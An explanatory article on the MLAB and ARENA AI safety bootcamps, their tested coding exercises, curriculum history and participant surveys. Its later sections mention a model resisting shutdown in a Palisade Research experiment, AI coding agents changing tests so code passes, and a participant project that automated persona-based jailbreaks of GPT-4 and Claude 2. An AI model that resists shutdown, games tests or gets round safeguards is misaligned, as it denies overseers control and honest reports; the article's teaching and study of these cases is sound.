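# Coding exercises with tests and reference solutions in the MLAB and ARENA AI safety bootcamps

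## What are MLAB and ARENA, and where did their teaching format come from?

The coding exercises in MLAB and ARENA start with a stub, a function that has a name, inputs and a description but no body. The learner writes the body and runs a unit test, a short program that calls the function on chosen inputs and reports whether the output is right. Anyone who gets stuck can open the reference solution, the course author's working version with comments.

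MLAB (the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp) and ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) are intensive machine learning courses for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, ran MLAB twice in Berkeley, California, in 2022. ARENA, a separate programme based in London, adopted much of MLAB's material and had run eight times by the summer of 2026. Both courses are organised into exercise sets, each of which is a sequence of explanations, stubs, tests, hints and solutions on one topic and usually takes a day or more. Participants write Python, mostly with PyTorch, a library for building neural networks out of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions).

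### The two bootcamps

Redwood Research organised the first MLAB with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka and Buck (2021), in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, offered about 20 places on a course from 3 to 22 January 2022, with travel, housing and food paid. "Buck" is the forum name of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer at the time. The course had 28 participants (Buck and Nadeau, 2022, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*). The second round followed in August 2022, and Redwood has no plans for a third.

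The course was for strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, enough to know what an eigenvector is and to pick up Jacobian matrices quickly. Buck and Nadeau expected about half of the second intake to be students and half professionals. They described a day of about eight hours of pair programming, in which two people work on the same code and take turns typing, plus lectures and readings. Participants worked five days a week, with an optional sixth. Paid teaching assistants (TAs) supported them and had to either know the material already or have a free month to study it. The organisers preferred deep understanding to full coverage and did not expect everyone to finish each day's exercises.

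Participants spent most of the January curriculum building things. In the first week they wrote a renderer, a program that draws images, to practice working with arrays. They then rebuilt ResNet, an image-recognition network, layer by layer, and loaded the weights of a trained model into it. They also wrote a small clone of parts of PyTorch, focusing mostly on backpropagation, which calculates how a network's error depends on each of its weights. The second week covered transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and participants built two early ones, BERT and GPT-2, from scratch. The third week covered training across several processors, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more interpretability. An optional fourth week was for projects.

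Very little of this dealt with alignment itself. Shlegeris reasoned that alignment research on machine-learning systems requires basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so participants might as well study the systems first.

An ARENA day is much like an MLAB day. The call for its second edition, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (2023), compares the programme to MLAB and sets hours of nine to five on weekdays. Participants do a short set of required readings in the morning, then work through structured exercises in pairs, with TAs available to help. Later weeks allow more choice and project work. *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants* (2026) keeps this pattern for about 30 participants, who should code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They complete about eight hours of reading and exercises before they arrive.

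The second edition of ARENA lasted six weeks. By 2025 the organisers had cut the course to five. *ARENA 5.0 call for applicants* and *ARENA 6.0 call for applicants* both list this length and make the first week optional for people who already know the basics.

### The App Academy connection

Shlegeris had learned and taught web programming in a similar way before. Kush Patel and Ned Ruggeri, a former Google engineer, founded App Academy in 2012, and it soon settled on a twelve-week web programming course. In *Interview with Kush Patel, founder of App Academy* (Eggleston, 2014), Patel said he first tried to learn to code the way he had learned mathematics, spending 90% of his time reading and 10% doing proofs, and concluded that programming needs the opposite proportions. Ruggeri was lead instructor in San Francisco, and the school recruited its TAs from the top 5% of its students.

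Shlegeris was one of those recruits. He enrolled during a university summer holiday, and App Academy offered him a job two weeks before he graduated. In 2014 he explained in 80,000 Hours' *App Academy interview with Buck Shlegeris* why he had learned more there than he would have from a solo project. Students worked 60 or more hours a week, working in pairs kept them from slacking off, and someone who knew the material was there when they got stuck. Without that help, he said, learners waste a lot of time on things that don't work. He was on the school's staff by then, which is a reason to discount his praise a little, but he also volunteered that he had gained less than most because he could already program. He did not mention tests or solution files.

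App Academy's exercises did come with both tests and reference solutions, at least at some point. Its repository *jump start*, a preparatory course in the programming language Ruby, includes a sample exercise in which students write a function to find the position of the lowest number that occurs only once in a list. The file has an empty function, followed by lines that call it and print whether the result matches the expected answer. Solutions to the course's problem sets are in a separate folder, and App Academy tells students to read them after each problem and never beforehand. In *Assessment 2*, a group of one-hour practice exams, students get their score by counting the lines that print "true". App Academy's *Introduction* to a later preparatory course gives the same advice about solutions, with the explanation that students will pick up shortcuts and good habits from them.

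The repository is undated, but it links to the documentation for Ruby 2.2, which came out at the end of 2014. Shlegeris was a student there before then, so he may have worked with different files.

The link between App Academy and MLAB is clearer for the people involved than for the teaching method. Ruggeri and Shlegeris designed the first MLAB curriculum together, as Habryka and Buck announced. Pair work and help on the spot were central to both courses. But neither MLAB call credits App Academy with the tests. One mentions App Academy as Ruggeri's company, and the other mentions it as a course that Shlegeris enjoyed despite having more experience than his classmates. The claim that MLAB took its tested exercises from App Academy is therefore only a reasonable inference.

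### Shlegeris's argument for small tasks

People can learn machine learning by reading papers or by trying to reproduce the results of an important one. MLAB instead had participants implement small things in a carefully planned order because "you get way faster feedback loops", as Shlegeris put it in the call he wrote with Nadeau. He acknowledged that the choice also reflected some of his slightly unusual views about machine-learning research.

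He gave the longer version in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022), between the two MLABs. He argued that people learn quick tasks much better than slow ones because they get many more repetitions. Learners should therefore find the parts of a skill that take less than a minute and get very fast at them before turning to the rest. His example was writing five lines of ordinary code, such as code that reverses a list, filters it and sorts what remains. Programmers spend much of their day on such fragments, so writing them faster saves time directly. It also helps them concentrate, because they forget less of a larger problem when they leave it for one minute instead of two.

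Reproducing a paper does badly by this standard. It may take a week, the experiments run for hours, and when one fails the learner often cannot tell why. Shlegeris suggested that learners instead write the components of a neural network and compare them with a reference implementation, meaning code that already works. For instance, they can check whether their own GPT-2 does the same thing as the code OpenAI released. He estimated that the code for the whole model is about 150 lines and considered it fairly easy to write, although training the model is hard.

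A unit test runs that comparison with a single command. MLAB's ResNet and BERT exercises can be checked the same way, because a network with a faulty layer will usually give visibly wrong answers once it is loaded with a trained model's weights.

Shlegeris based the argument on his experience as a programmer and teacher, and gave no measurement of how much faster anyone learns. He wanted learners to drill the small skills first, but his argument does not cover how they should later learn the slow ones, such as getting a large model to train or working out why an experiment failed.

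### Earlier courses with self-checking exercises

The format of coding exercises with tests and reference solutions predates MLAB, even within machine learning. More than three years before MLAB, OpenAI published *Spinning Up in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2018), a free course that included a few warm-up exercises. OpenAI's *Exercises* lists a file to complete and a solution for each of the coding tasks in its first problem set. In the first exercise, the learner writes a function that returns the log-likelihood of each sample drawn from a batch of Gaussian distributions, given the distributions' means and log standard deviations. Running the file tests the function by comparing its outputs on random inputs with those of a known-good implementation.

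The remaining exercises in that problem set can't be checked quickly. In the second, the learner writes a policy, the part of a reinforcement-learning program that chooses actions. The check trains the policy for three to five minutes on a simulated pendulum-balancing task and passes it if the average score over the last five rounds exceeds 500 or the score reaches the maximum of 1,000. The third exercise has no automatic check. The learner runs the finished algorithm on several tasks for about ten minutes, looks for signs of learning, and can run OpenAI's version for comparison.

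In another exercise, learners look for a bug that makes the program learn worse without producing an error message. OpenAI called such silent failures the hardest part of writing reinforcement-learning code. They are a problem for Shlegeris's approach because the feedback that would expose them is inherently slow.

OpenAI meant the material for classrooms as well as for people studying alone. *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, OpenAI's announcement of the course, mentions a workshop planned for early 2019 with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. It is unknown whether Shlegeris or Ruggeri drew on the course.

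General programming courses use the format too. Exercism, a collection of practice problems, includes a test suite and an example solution in the folder of each Ruby exercise. In *learn ruby*, another set of exercises for beginners, students run the supplied tests, read the error message, fix the code and run the tests again. MLAB applied the format to transformers and interpretability, and had participants work through the exercises full-time and in pairs for several weeks.

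### From MLAB to ARENA

According to his forum profile, Callum McDougall founded ARENA and has since done interpretability research at Anthropic and DeepMind. The first edition took place before late April 2023, when the call for the second appeared. A grant notice from Open Philanthropy, one of the programme's funders, mentions earlier support in February 2023, which suggests ARENA was under way or in preparation by then. The second edition ran from 22 May to 30 June 2023.

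In *ARENA 2.0*, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) acknowledge three sources for the curriculum: MLAB, alignment researcher Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, and feedback from the first ARENA, which had borrowed heavily from the other two. They also credit MLAB's example for their emphasis on exercises, which were meant to teach participants to use techniques rather than just read about them.

In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall (2024) thanks everyone who worked on the two MLABs because their exercises "underpin most of the first chapter of material", which covers neural-network fundamentals. For the chapter on transformers, he credits the tutorial notebooks of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. In a reply under the 2023 call, an organiser similarly said that the first week of MLAB closely matches the first week of ARENA, apart from a few additions such as type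 checking, debugging and the use of GPT models while coding.

After the first week the two courses diverge, and ARENA has kept changing.

| Subject | MLAB, January 2022 | ARENA, May–June 2023 | ARENA, October–November 2026 (as announced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network basics | Week 1 | 5 days | Optional first week |
| Transformers and interpretability | Week 2 and part of week 3 | 8 days | 1 week |
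| Reinforcement learning | Part of week 3 | 7 days | 1 week |
| Training at scale | Parts of weeks 2 and 3 | 4 days | No separate chapter |
| Evaluations of language models | None | None | 1 week |
| Own project | Optional week 4 | Final days of the course | 1 week |

In the 2026 course, participants build their own GPT-2 and then turn to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its output. The exercises include linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, and steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering that activity. The reinforcement-learning week starts with basic theory and moves on to the methods developers use to train language models on human feedback. In the week on LLM evaluations (evals), which test what a large language model can do or tends to do, participants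 write their own multiple-choice benchmark and run it on current models. They also build agents, which are language models that act through tools, and are introduced to AI control, the study of how to use a model safely without trusting it.

The newest exercises differ even more from MLAB's. *New ARENA material* (2026) introduces a chapter on alignment science, with five exercise sets that take a day or two each. One covers emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. In another, learners build a small version of Petri, a tool in which one AI model prompts another over many turns to draw out harmful behaviour.

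## How does a tested exercise work, and how is one written?

On ARENA's backpropagation day, participants build a small copy of PyTorch, and one of the first functions they write is `log_back`. They read an explanation of the idea and then come to the stub, which in shortened form looks like this:

```python
def log_back(grad_out: Arr, out: Arr, x: Arr) -> Arr:
    '''Backward step for the natural logarithm.
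    grad_out: how the loss changes with out
    out: log(x), already computed
    x: the original input
    '''
    pass

tests.test_log_back(log_back)
```

The top line gives the function's name, the type of each input and the type of the result. `Arr` is an array from NumPy, the numerical library participants use to build their copy. The docstring, between triple quotes, describes the inputs and the expected output. `pass` does nothing and marks where the learner's code belongs. The last line runs the test on the finished function. In *Arena stuff*, a working file from early 2024, the learner rrampage completed the function with one line, `return grad_out/x`.

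Many exercises also come with hints, and the reference solution stays hidden until the learner opens it. ARENA gives advice on how much an exercise matters and how long to spend on it. For example, HDU CS Wiki's *Einops, Einsum & Tensor Manipulation*, a Chinese translation of some of the preparatory exercises, includes a group of ten tasks in which learners rearrange pictures of digits to match a target image. ARENA rates the group two out of five for difficulty and three out of five for importance, and sets a limit of 45 minutes. It advises learners to try for at least five minutes before looking at a solution.

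An ARENA graduate gives more detailed advice in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (2025). Learners who are stuck on something important, such as the attention mechanism in a transformer, should work out what information they lack, take only that from the solution and return to the problem. For useful chores that involve no interesting ideas, such as logging results, they can just read the solution and remember it.

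The format resembles test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before they write the code that should pass it. Deciding what the code should do is a large part of the work in test-driven development, but in ARENA the course author has already done it. One preparatory exercise, `gather_2d`, has the learner write checks instead. ARENA supplies a working function and a test that it already passes, and asks the learner to add at least three assertions, which are lines that stop the program if some condition is false. One assertion in the reference solution requires the output to have the same shape as the array of indexes. Nothing checks the learner's assertions, so someone who writes none also passes.

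### Choosing inputs that expose mistakes

Backpropagation starts from the loss, the number that measures a network's error, and works backwards. When the program reaches `log_back`, it has already computed `grad_out`, the rate at which the loss changes with log(x). Since log(x) changes with x at a rate of 1/x, the chain rule says that the loss changes with x at a rate of `grad_out / x`.

Suppose the test uses `grad_out = [2, 2]` and `x = [1, 4]`, so the right answer is `[2, 0.5]`. (These numbers are illustrative, and ARENA's own tests may use others.) A learner who forgets to divide by `x` returns `[2, 2]` and fails the test. If `x` were `[1, 1]`, the right answer would also be `[2, 2]`, and the faulty function would pass. Another learner might forget `grad_out` and return `1/x`. That gives `[1, 0.25]`, which also fails the first test, but the mistake would go unnoticed if `grad_out` contained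 only ones.

The next function, `unbroadcast`, is harder. When NumPy combines arrays of different shapes, it "broadcasts" the smaller one, stretching it to fit. Adding a list of three numbers to an array with two rows and three columns uses each number twice, once per row. Going backwards, the program has to add up the gradients from both uses. `unbroadcast` does this by summing an array back to its original shape.

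One test could use a 2-by-3 array of ones that must be summed back to shape (3,). Adding down the columns correctly gives [2, 2, 2]. A learner who adds along the rows instead gets [3, 3], which has the wrong length and the wrong values. A 3-by-3 array of ones would be a poor test because both sums give [3, 3, 3].

Even the 2-by-3 test checks only one of the function's two steps. The solution in rrampage's file first removes dimensions that broadcasting added at the front, then sums over dimensions that originally had length 1. Returning a 2-by-3 array to shape (3,) uses only the first step. To check the second, the author also needs a case such as returning the same array to shape (2, 1), where the answer is a column of two threes.

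Later exercises reuse these functions. The backward step for multiplication calls `unbroadcast`, and in `forward_and_back` the learner chains the functions to find the gradients of log(a × b × log(c)). This can expose a fault that an early test missed, but not if the inputs all have the same shape. ARENA has four separate tests for the function that puts the steps of a calculation in order. They cover a simple chain, a chain that branches, branches that rejoin, and a loop, for which the function should raise an error.

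### What each kind of check misses

In the exercises that HDU CS Wiki translated, a typical test first compares the shape of the learner's output with the expected shape, then compares the values. The shape check helps find mixed-up dimensions, and its error message reports the shape of the learner's output. But a function that returns only zeros can still pass the shape check.

Fixed values are stricter if the author chooses them well. In `batched_logsumexp`, learners calculate log(sum(exp(x))) for each row of a matrix. The obvious code fails on large numbers because exp(1000) is too big for the computer to store, so the test includes a row of 1,000s and a row of −1,000s. Only a function that avoids the problem returns the correct result for both.

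The same exercise also compares the learner's function with PyTorch's version on a random 10-by-20 matrix. Random inputs cover combinations that the author might not have thought of, but they often miss failures that occur only on unusual inputs. The values here come from a standard normal distribution and almost never exceed 5 in absolute value, so the obvious code would pass if the test didn't also include the fixed rows.

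Some tests check properties of the output. Softmax turns a row of numbers into probabilities, and its test checks that these lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1, keep the order of the inputs, and stay the same when every input increases by the same amount. A function that doubled its inputs before applying softmax would pass all of these checks. The fixed-value check catches the error because the first probability for the logarithms of 1 to 5 should be 1/15, and the faulty function returns 1/55.

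Tests can also reject correct code. `sample_distribution` draws random events with given probabilities. Its test makes 10 million draws and allows the events' frequencies to differ from those probabilities by little more than 0.001. With 10,000 draws, the frequency of an event with probability 0.4 would typically be off by about 0.005, so a correct function would usually fail. According to the docstring, learners who believe their solution is correct should increase the number of draws.

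To check a whole hand-built ResNet, rrampage copied a trained model's weights into it and ran both networks on ten images. The check passes if the two networks choose the same class for every image. This is a demanding test of dozens of layers at once, but it misses numerical errors too small to change the chosen class.

The comparison also misses mistakes in how the learner's batch-normalisation layers use stored averages. These layers rescale a network's values using averages from the current images during training and stored averages afterwards, but neither network in rrampage's file leaves training mode. ARENA tests those layers separately. The comparison can fail even when the learner's architecture is correct, because the program matches weights by position. If the learner declares the layers in a different order, the weights may end up in the wrong places.

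All of these checks depend on the author being right. Suppose an author left the second step out of the reference solution for `unbroadcast` and used that solution to calculate the expected answers. On inputs that need the second step, the test would pass learners who made the same mistake and fail those who did not. Comparing with PyTorch, as the `batched_logsumexp` test does, reduces this risk. Descriptions can also be wrong. According to the docstring for the logarithm of softmax in the translated exercises, each row should sum to 1. In fact, the exponentials of the values in each row should sum to 1, and the expected values in the test sum to about −12.3.

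A passed test is also weak evidence of understanding, because learners can try one axis after another until the test passes, or copy the answer. rrampage's version of `unbroadcast` begins with the comment "SOLUTION", which also appears in reference solutions that HDU CS Wiki reproduced, so rrampage probably copied the reference solution. ARENA used to advise against AI coding assistants for this reason. McDougall now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster, and do by hand only the exercises that seem worth it.

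### How McDougall writes an exercise set

McDougall begins with code that already runs, preferably a notebook with output that is easy to see. For the exercises on indirect object identification (how GPT-2 predicts who receives something in a sentence), he used a demonstration by Neel Nanda. For superposition, the way a network stores more features than it has dimensions, he used a notebook from Anthropic. For function vectors, which capture a task such as "give the opposite of this word" in a model's internal activity, he had only a short demonstration of the software, so he worked mostly from the paper, and some of its authors answered his questions.

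He then reproduces the main results himself. When he does not understand something, he works it out and writes himself an explanation, which he later polishes for students. He puts nearly all the code into short functions with typed inputs, docstrings and far more comments than usual, because students will read them as reference solutions. For each of these three sets, he did most of the replication in one intense weekend.

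Finally, he turns the notebook into exercises, using his own experience to judge what students will need. If he had to understand one key idea to write a piece of code, he tries to build an exercise that tests only that idea. He also writes hints for many of the places where he got stuck.

The superposition set includes a good example. Anthropic's researchers defined the dimensionality of a feature, which is roughly the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself:

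Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. If two features of length 1 share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, the sum is 1 + 1 and each has a dimensionality of 1/2.

In Anthropic's notebook, this calculation was inside a function for drawing a graph, where a reader could easily run it without noticing it. McDougall thought the concept was worth learning, so he moved the calculation into its own function and made that an exercise. The exercise suits a unit test well because it is short, contains one idea and has a definite answer.

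The exercises on indirect object identification had a different problem, because McDougall had written several versions of path patching, some of them complicated. Path patching changes the signal along one route through a network to find out what the output depends on. McDougall made the simplest version the first exercise, where the learner patches the route from one component to the final value of the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. The later exercises could then build up to a bar chart from the original paper.

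That chart fits his advice to end each section with a satisfying result, such as a graph or some text from a language model, instead of only a passed test. His main reason is to keep students motivated, but the result also gives them another check, since a chart that looks nothing like the published one suggests a mistake that the unit tests missed.

The method also influences which topics ARENA teaches. McDougall looks for active areas of research that combine theory with coding and do not need too much computing power. He left out causal tracing, an influential method for locating where a model stores a fact, partly because research on it had slowed. A test could check the algorithm well, but he also thought it would be unsatisfying to implement because it requires following exact steps carefully and contains few distinct ideas.

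### One master file

Participants need the same exercises in several forms. *ARENA Tech tips* (zachlipp, 2024) gave a study group three ways to run them: in Google Colab, which runs notebooks online, in a notebook on their own computer, or as a Python script. Participants also have web pages to read and solution files to consult.

ARENA generates the notebooks, web pages and solution files for each exercise set from one master file, which contains the explanations, the tests and the complete functions. The exercise version replaces the body of each function with a placeholder, while the solution version keeps the body. An author therefore needs to correct an explanation or rename an input only once, and the exercise still matches its solution. But a mistake in the master file also reaches every version.

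The website that McDougall launched in 2026 also builds its pages from the exercise files in ARENA's public repository. Learners can download the material to give to a language model, or ask a model about it in a sidebar.

### Exercises without a single right answer

Unit tests work when the author knows what a function should return. The right output is harder to know when participants design an evaluation of a language model, such as a set of multiple-choice questions to measure whether the model tends to seek power. A program can check that every question has the right number of options and a label for the answer that indicates power-seeking, but whether the question measures power-seeking is a matter of judgement.

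*Designing evals*, an anonymous guide to ARENA's material on the subject, describes two substitutes. Before writing any questions, the learner writes a specification that defines the property and explains how to measure it. The learner then writes a rubric that describes low, middle and high scores, so that a language model can grade the questions consistently.

Consistent grading can still be wrong. If the rubric gives marks for good writing alone, the model will approve well-written questions that measure nothing, much as faulty code passes a test based on a faulty reference. Professional evaluators have a similar problem with open-ended answers. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, typically has people or AI systems answer its questions, then reviews and refines the questions and the marking guidance together. It does two or three rounds of this before finalising an evaluation.

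The reference solution has a different role in these exercises because it is one of many possible answers, and a learner's work may look nothing like it and still be good. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* notes that the difficulty of creating a dataset varies a lot with the property the learner chooses. It says the exercises on building agents seemed "fuzzy" for a similar reason, and suggests looking at more of the solutions there.

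ARENA added more material of this kind to its eighth edition, in May and June 2026, including McDougall's chapter on alignment science. Supplied tests still show what individual functions should do. For the larger questions, several exercise sets have learners reproduce a published finding. For instance, after building their small version of Petri, learners use it to reproduce some of the original paper's results on whether models report wrongdoing. This is like comparing a hand-built ResNet with a trained one, but the results match less closely because language models can answer differently each time. A learner who gets a different result has to decide whether the cause is a bug, chance or a change in the model.

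In other exercises, learners have to interpret a result, and code that runs perfectly can still leave the answer open. One set examines an experiment by Palisade Research in which a model took steps to avoid being shut down before it had finished a list of tasks. Learners change features of the experiment to find out whether the model resisted because it is misaligned or for a more innocent reason, such as confusion about its instructions. For example, they might make the shutdown instruction clearer and see whether the model stops resisting.

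In the exercise set on emergent misalignment, McDougall gives learners a steering experiment that has already failed and asks them to explain what went wrong inside the model. He included exercises like this partly because of how AI coding agents behave. He argues that they are good at writing a decent first version of an experiment and its tests, but with further attempts they may start changing the tests so that the code passes.

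## How do participants and organisers judge the format?

Most participants in MLAB and ARENA liked the practical work and left feeling much more capable. But the surveys cover whole courses, so they cannot separate the effect of the exercises from that of the lectures, the TAs and the other learners.

At the end of the first MLAB, Redwood asked participants what had surprised them. According to Buck and Nadeau, people found the course more useful than they had expected, and many were surprised by how much they liked the focus on implementing things. Several had worried they knew too much or too little machine learning, but found the material valuable anyway. People had also expected more about alignment, which came up mainly in question sessions with researchers and in casual conversation. These answers appeared in an advertisement for the second MLAB, so the organisers had a reason to choose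 flattering ones.

A 2025 graduate made the same comment about ARENA in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, finding almost nothing in the course on how to align AI systems, apart from one stage of training on human feedback. A reader replied that people could learn about alignment elsewhere and take ARENA for the skills. ARENA's newer chapter on alignment science partly fills the gap.

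Redwood's hiring is another sign of what the organisers thought. It hired three of the 28 participants and three TAs, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so the four offers to participants probably came from a pool of nine or ten people. That is a high rate, but Redwood had picked these people from many applicants and then watched them program for three weeks, so the course may have worked partly as a long job interview.

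ARENA's job outcomes are also hard to attribute to the exercises. McDougall and O'Rourke reported that OpenAI hired one participant from the second edition. Six people left the eighth edition with full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had their offers before the course began.

### ARENA's before-and-after surveys

ARENA surveys its participants before the first day and on the last day. According to its report on the eighth edition, the 26 people who finished rated their enjoyment of the exercises at 8.1 out of 10 and the quality of the teaching at 8.7. They also rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

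| Week | Topic, before and after | One task, before and after | Estimated weeks to learn alone | Number who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network basics | 5.7 to 8.0 | Using PyTorch: 4.3 to 7.0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 to 6.3 | Identifying circuits: 4.3 to 7.9 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 to 6.0 | Building a PPO agent: 2.9 to 7.6 | 3.3 | 8 |
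| LLM evaluations | 3.7 to 7.3 | Designing an evaluation: 5.0 to 8.1 | 1.3 | 1 |

A circuit is a group of components in a network that together do one job. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other three participants preferred the final week, which is for projects and careers.

These are large gains in confidence, but confidence is a weak measure of skill. By the last day, two weeks had passed since participants worked on a PPO agent, in a program that the course author had already divided into functions. Their ratings do not show whether they could build a PPO agent from an empty file.

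ARENA also asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most considered them about right, but a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which would make their gains look too large. Two thought they had rated themselves too high.

The participants were also unusual. ARENA chose them from 571 applicants, and 12 of the 26 had doctorates or were working towards them. They might have improved a lot on any intensive course, and the report has no comparison group.

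On average, participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the content of the four taught weeks on their own, which is the sum of the four weekly estimates. By this estimate, ARENA was about 2.4 times as fast as studying alone. ARENA compares the 9.6 weeks with the full five-week programme, but the fifth week is for projects and the estimates leave it out. One participant gave less weight to speed and said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

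Only one of the general questions was about the exercises alone, and it asked how much participants enjoyed them. In the eighth edition, its average was the lowest of the seven general ratings, just below the 8.2 for achieving personal goals. It was also the lowest in the fifth and sixth editions, where ARENA reported averages of 8.7 and 8.0. These ratings are still good, and hard exercises can teach well without being much fun.

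Enjoyment scores for the whole programme show no clear trend. They were 9.3 in the fifth edition, 8.9 in the sixth, 9.7 in the seventh (according to ARENA) and 8.8 in the eighth.

### Evals week and fast feedback

Shlegeris chose small exercises because learners get feedback on them quickly. ARENA's participants get less feedback in evals week, because unit tests cannot check whether a question measures what its author intended. They often found that week's exercises less polished than earlier ones and said it was harder to tell whether they were on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Only one of the 26 named evals week as their favourite part.

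Yet their confidence in evals rose by 3.6 points, more than for any other week's topic. Evals also had the largest rise in the fifth and sixth editions. The top individual task varied more between editions. Confidence rose most for designing evaluations in the fifth, identifying circuits in the sixth and building a PPO agent in the eighth. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so small differences between these gains mean little.

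The result shows that people can become much more confident without a quick check on each piece of work, but it is poor evidence that they learned as much as they would have with one. Evals may be easier to learn, as the estimate of 1.3 weeks suggests, and ARENA reports that participants felt they could have picked up much of the material independently. Evals were also the last topic before the final survey, so participants remembered them best. Without failed tests to reveal mistakes, someone may also design a weak evaluation, never find out, and leave overconfident.

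The week's unpopularity isn't clear evidence in favour of fast feedback either, because participants can evidently enjoy work without unit tests, at least when they choose it themselves. Their own projects have no supplied tests or reference solutions, but eight of the 28 people in the fifth edition liked the project week best, as many as chose interpretability. The number who preferred the project week fell to five of 27 in the sixth edition and three of 26 in the eighth.

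In 2023, participants gave the chapter on transformers and interpretability a median score of 9 out of 10 for being well structured, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training at scale. McDougall and O'Rourke thought the two lower scores were largely because fewer people had tried out those chapters beforehand. Participants who wanted to learn about training at scale and human feedback also complained that the exercises relied on existing libraries, which hid the details they needed to understand. They would rather have built more from first principles.

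Reinforcement learning was once unpopular, but by 2026 it was the second most popular week. The evals chapter has not yet recovered, although ARENA rebuilt its agent exercises for the sixth edition using Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations.

### Pairs, lectures and unfinished exercises

Participants in ARENA's eighth edition disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else. Most liked it, and many called it the most valuable format for the curriculum, partly because they learned skills from each other that ARENA does not teach. ARENA tries to prevent bad matches by having participants fill in a two-minute form at the end of each day. A program uses the answers to pair people with those they work with best.

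A weaker partner can gain a lot from pairing. *deco's quick takes*, a post Claude edited from deco's own draft, describes an example from ARBOx, a two-week course in Oxford that uses ARENA's material. deco was an experienced Swift programmer but struggled to remember basic PyTorch syntax, while deco's partners had worked or studied in machine learning. The partners were patient, and deco found that having someone explain a concept was worth twice as much as struggling alone. But deco later went back through the fundamentals more slowly, with flashcards and extra reading, to understand them instead of just completing exercises. A passed test is even weaker evidence of what each person understands when they work in a pair.

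About ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures. Several found them rushed, especially in reinforcement learning, while a similar number praised them. Suggestions included longer lectures with less time for pair programming, reading the material first and discussing it later, and giving people a map of the main concepts the evening before. After the sixth edition, ARENA had noted that some people would prefer no lectures at all.

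Participants often leave exercises unfinished. Some in the eighth edition said that they and others had got only about halfway through the interpretability material. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* counts nine days of content in the 2025 interpretability week, and repeats a secondhand claim that the exercises for one of those days could fill a whole week. Some of the new alignment science exercise sets are also too long to finish in a day.

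Even so, 20 of the 26 thought the eighth edition was the right length. The other six found it too short, mainly because they wanted time to review what they had learned and catch up if they fell behind.

Because time is short, participants tend to miss some of the exercises that most resemble research. In the comments under the 2025 guide, one reader praised the bonus exercises at the end of many sets for being more open-ended and closer to research. The author replied that most people on the in-person course did not have time for them.

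It also affects how participants use the solutions. A former participant and TA, writing in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, estimates the working day at about six hours. Participants often have to skip exercises or look at the answers to finish even the shorter sets in that time. ARENA recommends doing so, and the writer agrees, given the time available. The solutions therefore help people keep up with the timetable as well as get unstuck. These accounts openly describe copying, but none mentions the other obvious shortcut, adjusting code until the test passes without understanding why.

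### From exercises to research

The same former TA, now a research manager at the AI safety fellowship MATS, argues that ARENA's exercises remove the uncertainty of research because they are small, have one right answer and come with tests. Researchers have to design the experiment, set up the computing and make decisions without an answer to check against.

The exercises also supply most of the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). Participants have no time to tune them or to learn to recognise when a bad setting is why a model fails to train. Both are among the slow skills that Shlegeris left out of his argument for small tasks.

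The proposal would replace the exercises with four one-week research projects, preceded by an optional week on practical skills such as estimating computing needs and coding with AI. Applicants would study ARENA's material beforehand and take a test on it.

A participant who posts as sturb said that solving ARENA's problems had not made sturb much better at research, and that most of the really valuable material could fit into a week. The confidence, the friendships and the people in the shared London office had helped more. Even so, sturb considered ARENA much better for most people than not doing it.

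James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, liked the idea of week-long projects but didn't want them to replace ARENA. He expected participants who already knew the material to learn more from the projects than from ARENA. But he doubted that such a programme would find enough applicants, because people generally struggle to work through the material alone. He added that many programmes already offer research, while fewer teach the skills for it. Another commenter predicted that participants would arrive rusty and lose hours to software problems.

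The critic thinks most ARENA participants could complete a solid project without doing the exercises first. Projects from the second edition far exceeded the organisers' expectations, which is some evidence that people can move quickly from exercises to research. One group automated a way to get around language models' safeguards by having them adopt a persona. The method worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the group tested it across 43 categories of misuse. But this group had two mentors, and there is no way to know what its members would have done without the exercises.

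The critic also suspects that ARENA helps people's careers mostly by showing that they got in. At least four people went from ARBOx to competitive fellowships after only two weeks of training, and the critic suspects they would have had a very good chance anyway. Hindmarch takes the same fact as a sign that a structured course makes people better applicants. ARENA's unpublished comparison of applicants close to the cut-off found that attending had an effect, but Hindmarch concedes that the prestige of getting a place could explain it. An organiser of ARBOx replied that when participants rated the course at its end, their average agreement that it had developed their technical skills was 9.15 out of 10, far higher than for statements about signalling, though this too is a self-rating.

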